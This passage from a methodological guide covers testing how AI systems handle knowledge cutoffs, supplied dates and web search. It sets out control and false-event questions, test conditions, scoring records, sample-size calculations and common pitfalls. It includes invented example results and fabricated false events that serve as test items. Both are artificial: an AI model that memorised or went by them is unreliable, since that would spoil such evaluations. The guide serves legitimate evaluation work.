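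| Stable fact (control) | Who wrote *Middlemarch*? | George Eliot |
| False event (control) | Summarize reactions to the central bank governor's resignation, which never happened | A statement that it found no such resignation, or can't confirm it |

Some of the requests for current facts shouldn't look like questions about time. *LLMLagBench* describes asking Llama 3.1 70B whether a certain level of lead in factory workers' blood required action. The level matched a limit that the European Union had set in February 2024, but the model's answer relied on older, looser US standards, with no caveat that they might be out of date.

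To check for a misstated cutoff, the tester should also ask about particular events, because a system can state the right cutoff and still claim knowledge of later months. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* measures models' accuracy on 2,226 facts separately from how often the models claim to know those facts.

The stable facts show whether a fix does harm. If accuracy on them falls when the tester adds a date or search, the addition has probably confused the model, changed the format of its answers or brought in irrelevant pages.

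The test needs false events because a system that accepts whatever users tell it would get a perfect score on true events alone. Each false event should closely match a true one in type, month and how surprising it is. Otherwise the system could do well by accepting dull news and rejecting strange news. The tester should check on the day of the test that none of the false events has come true, and should avoid inventing anything damaging about a real person.

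Suppose three systems with search each get 50 true events and 50 false ones, with these invented results:

| System | Accepts true events | Accepts false events | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with almost everything | 98% | 94% | 4 points |
| Doubts almost everything | 8% | 2% | 6 points |
| Checks its sources | 88% | 6% | 82 points |

Without search, even an ideal system can't tell the two groups apart. It should decline to confirm or deny either, so the tester should count a confident "yes" or "no" as an error.

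*Static Models, Dynamic World* (2026), a survey of how models handle time, also includes questions that have no answer yet because the outcome is undecided. A few of these are useful in tests that vary the supplied date. If asked who won the men's 100 metres at the 2028 Olympics, a system given a date in 2026 should explain that the race hasn't taken place. Given a date in January 2029, it should explain that the race has probably taken place but that it doesn't have the result.

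### Running the questions

The tester runs every question with neither the date nor search, with the date only, with search only, and with both, keeping the rest of the prompt the same. Comparing the last two is particularly useful because it shows whether the date still helps once the system can look things up, for example by letting it put the right year in its queries.

The tester then repeats part of the test with different supplied dates, such as the month of the cutoff and 6, 12, 18, 24 and 36 months later. If the system treats a date six months past the cutoff as correct but one 24 months past it as doubtful, its handling of dates will get worse during its normal period of use.

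Some of these dates will be in the real future, which limits what the test can measure. Nobody knows who will be finance minister in January 2029, and a search will find nothing from that year. For these dates, the tester can leave search off and score whether the system accepts the date, calculates from it and warns that its knowledge is three years old. Testing factual accuracy three years after the cutoff requires a model whose cutoff is already three years past.

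At least one test should supply a wrong date. October 2025 is a realistic choice, because a developer might leave last year's date in a prompt. It is also earlier than the model's cutoff, so the model knows about events after that date. *ExAnte* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses a "leakage rate" to measure how often models draw on later knowledge despite an explicit cutoff. In a test of an ordinary assistant, such leakage isn't necessarily a fault. If the user uploads a bank statement from September 2026, a good system points out that the statement is later than the supplied date. A system that never questions a date will miss the conflict, and one that doubts every date will notice it but fail when the date is right.

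### Why "what year is it?" is a poor test

When the date is in the prompt, a model can answer this question by copying it. The OLMo2 experiments showed that a model may do so while its verb tenses hardly change. A system could also give the right year and then address a letter to a finance minister who has since left office.

When the prompt doesn't include the date, a model's right answer may be luck. For example, a model that always answers 2026 when asked the year is correct only during 2026.

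The question is still useful for checking the setup. If the system can't repeat the supplied date, the date may not have reached the model. If it gives the exact day when the tester supplied no date, the product or the provider is probably adding one. The tester should use several wordings and separately count answers that give no year, because some OLMo2 versions gave no year for up to four of the ten prompts.

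### What to score

Whether the answer is right is only one of five things to record.

| Record | Possible results |
|---|---|
| Answer | Current, once correct, never correct, or declined |
| Supplied date | Used, used with doubts, or rejected |
| Search | Done when needed, missed when needed, or unnecessary |
| Years in the queries | None, the right year, or an earlier year the user didn't ask about |
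| Reasoning, if visible | Treats the date as real, or as an error, a test or fiction |

It helps to record when an outdated answer was correct. If a system names PyeongChang as the latest host of the Winter Olympics, its answer dates from between 2018 and 2021. Research on temporal alignment uses a decayed score that gives such answers partial credit, but a letter to a minister that uses the former minister's name is wrong.

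The system's logs should show whether it searched and what it searched for. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training models with reinforcement learning, gives an example log in which each line lists one attempt's queries, the documents found, the answer and the type of failure. With similar logs, a short program can count the queries that contain an outdated year. The logs also show when the model answered correctly from memory but should have searched, and those answers will become wrong when the facts change.

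The reasoning matters as well as the answer, because Gemini 3 sometimes answered correctly while treating its search results as simulated. A tester can search the reasoning for words such as "hypothetical", "simulated" and "future", then read the matches, since some will be harmless. Finding no problems doesn't prove that the model accepted the date, because many providers show only a summary of the reasoning.

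Large tests usually need a second model to score the answers, but that model also has a cutoff and may mark a correct answer about last month as false if it relies on its own memory. In *LLMLagBench*, DeepSeek-V3 gave each answer three ratings, and the benchmark uses only the one for agreement with the reference answer. On 500 questions, these ratings agreed well with those of two people, with kappa values of 0.81 and 0.83, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Errors still occur. For example, DeepSeek-V3 might give a high score to the answer that the boxer George Foreman "is still alive as of 2025", although he died in March of that year. People should check a sample of the scores, including those for plenty of denials.

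### How many questions are enough

Suppose a tester asks 200 questions about current facts without a date and a different 200 with one. The system gets 62% right without the date and 71% with it. The 95% interval for the difference is:

0.71 − 0.62 ± 1.96 × √(0.62 × 0.38 / 200 + 0.71 × 0.29 / 200) = 0.09 ± 0.092

The interval runs from about −0.2 to 18.2 percentage points. It includes zero, so the test hasn't established that the date helped. One group of questions may just have been easier.

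Asking the same 200 questions in both conditions removes that problem. Suppose the totals are the same, with 124 right answers without the date and 142 with it:

| | Right with date | Wrong with date |
|---|---|---|
| **Right without date** | 116 | 8 |
| **Wrong without date** | 26 | 50 |

The date made no difference to 166 questions. It corrected 26 answers and spoiled 8, a net gain of 18 questions, or 9 points. The interval now depends mainly on the 34 answers that changed:

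0.09 ± 1.96 × √(26 + 8 − (26 − 8)² / 200) / 200 = 0.09 ± 0.056

The gain is now between about 3.4 and 14.6 points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. With different questions in each condition, an interval this narrow would take about 545 questions per condition. The benefit of reusing questions depends on most answers staying the same. If the date had corrected 50 answers and spoiled 32, the gain would still be 9 points, but the margin of error would be 8.8 points.

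Models can answer the same question differently each time, so each question is worth running several times in each condition. The tester should average the repeats into one score per question, because five answers about one minister provide much less evidence of how a model handles other facts than answers about five different offices.

Detecting rare errors takes larger samples. A system that accepts the date in all 50 test conversations could still reject it in up to about 6% of conversations in general. Someone who compares 20 combinations of question set and date should also expect about one to look significant by chance. They should therefore decide in advance which comparison matters most and repeat the test for any surprising result.

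### What can spoil the test

- **Hidden dates.** If the provider adds a date or cutoff to the prompt, the condition with no addition isn't really free of one. The tester should check for this on each day of testing.
- **Old questions.** A question tests how a system handles unfamiliar events only until a newer model learns the answer. The questions on *LLMLagBench*'s leaderboard end in October 2025, so they can't locate the cutoff of a model whose knowledge runs to June 2026. *Re-Search* (2026), a test of how well models rediscover research ideas, uses papers from a 2026 conference and had to leave out the newest models for a similar reason. Publishing the questions makes this worse, because developers may collect them as training data.
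- **Expired answers.** If the finance minister resigns the day before the test, the answer key will mark a current answer wrong and an outdated one right. Each answer in the key needs a source and the date of the last check, and someone should check the changeable ones again on the day of the test.
- **Search left on.** Some products search automatically, so the conditions without search may include it. The logs for these conditions should contain no searches. If the tester can't see the logs, an accurate answer about yesterday's news is a strong sign that the system searched.
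- **Changing search results.** If the tester runs one condition on Monday and another on Friday, new articles may explain the difference. Running all the conditions for each question close together reduces this.
- **Earlier conversations.** A product that remembers past chats may carry the date or an answer from one condition into the next. Every question should start a new conversation, with any memory feature turned off.

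### When to repeat it

The full test is worth repeating after any change of model, because the cutoff, the response to dates and the decision to search can all change. The tester should first re-estimate the effective cutoff and replace the questions the new model has learned to answer. After a change to the system prompt or search tool, the tester should rerun the four main conditions but does not need to re-estimate the cutoff.

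Even an unchanged system needs regular tests, because its knowledge gets older and the provider may alter hidden text without notice. A monthly check with about 30 questions could catch a missing date or a broken search tool, though it's too small to detect a drop of a few points in accuracy. Another check in the first week of January would catch any year hard-coded in a prompt.

Scores from different months aren't directly comparable if the questions have changed. When replacing old questions, the tester can run both the old and new sets on the same system on the same day. If the system scores 75% on the old set and 68% on the new one, the new questions are probably harder, and the 7-point drop doesn't mean the system got worse.
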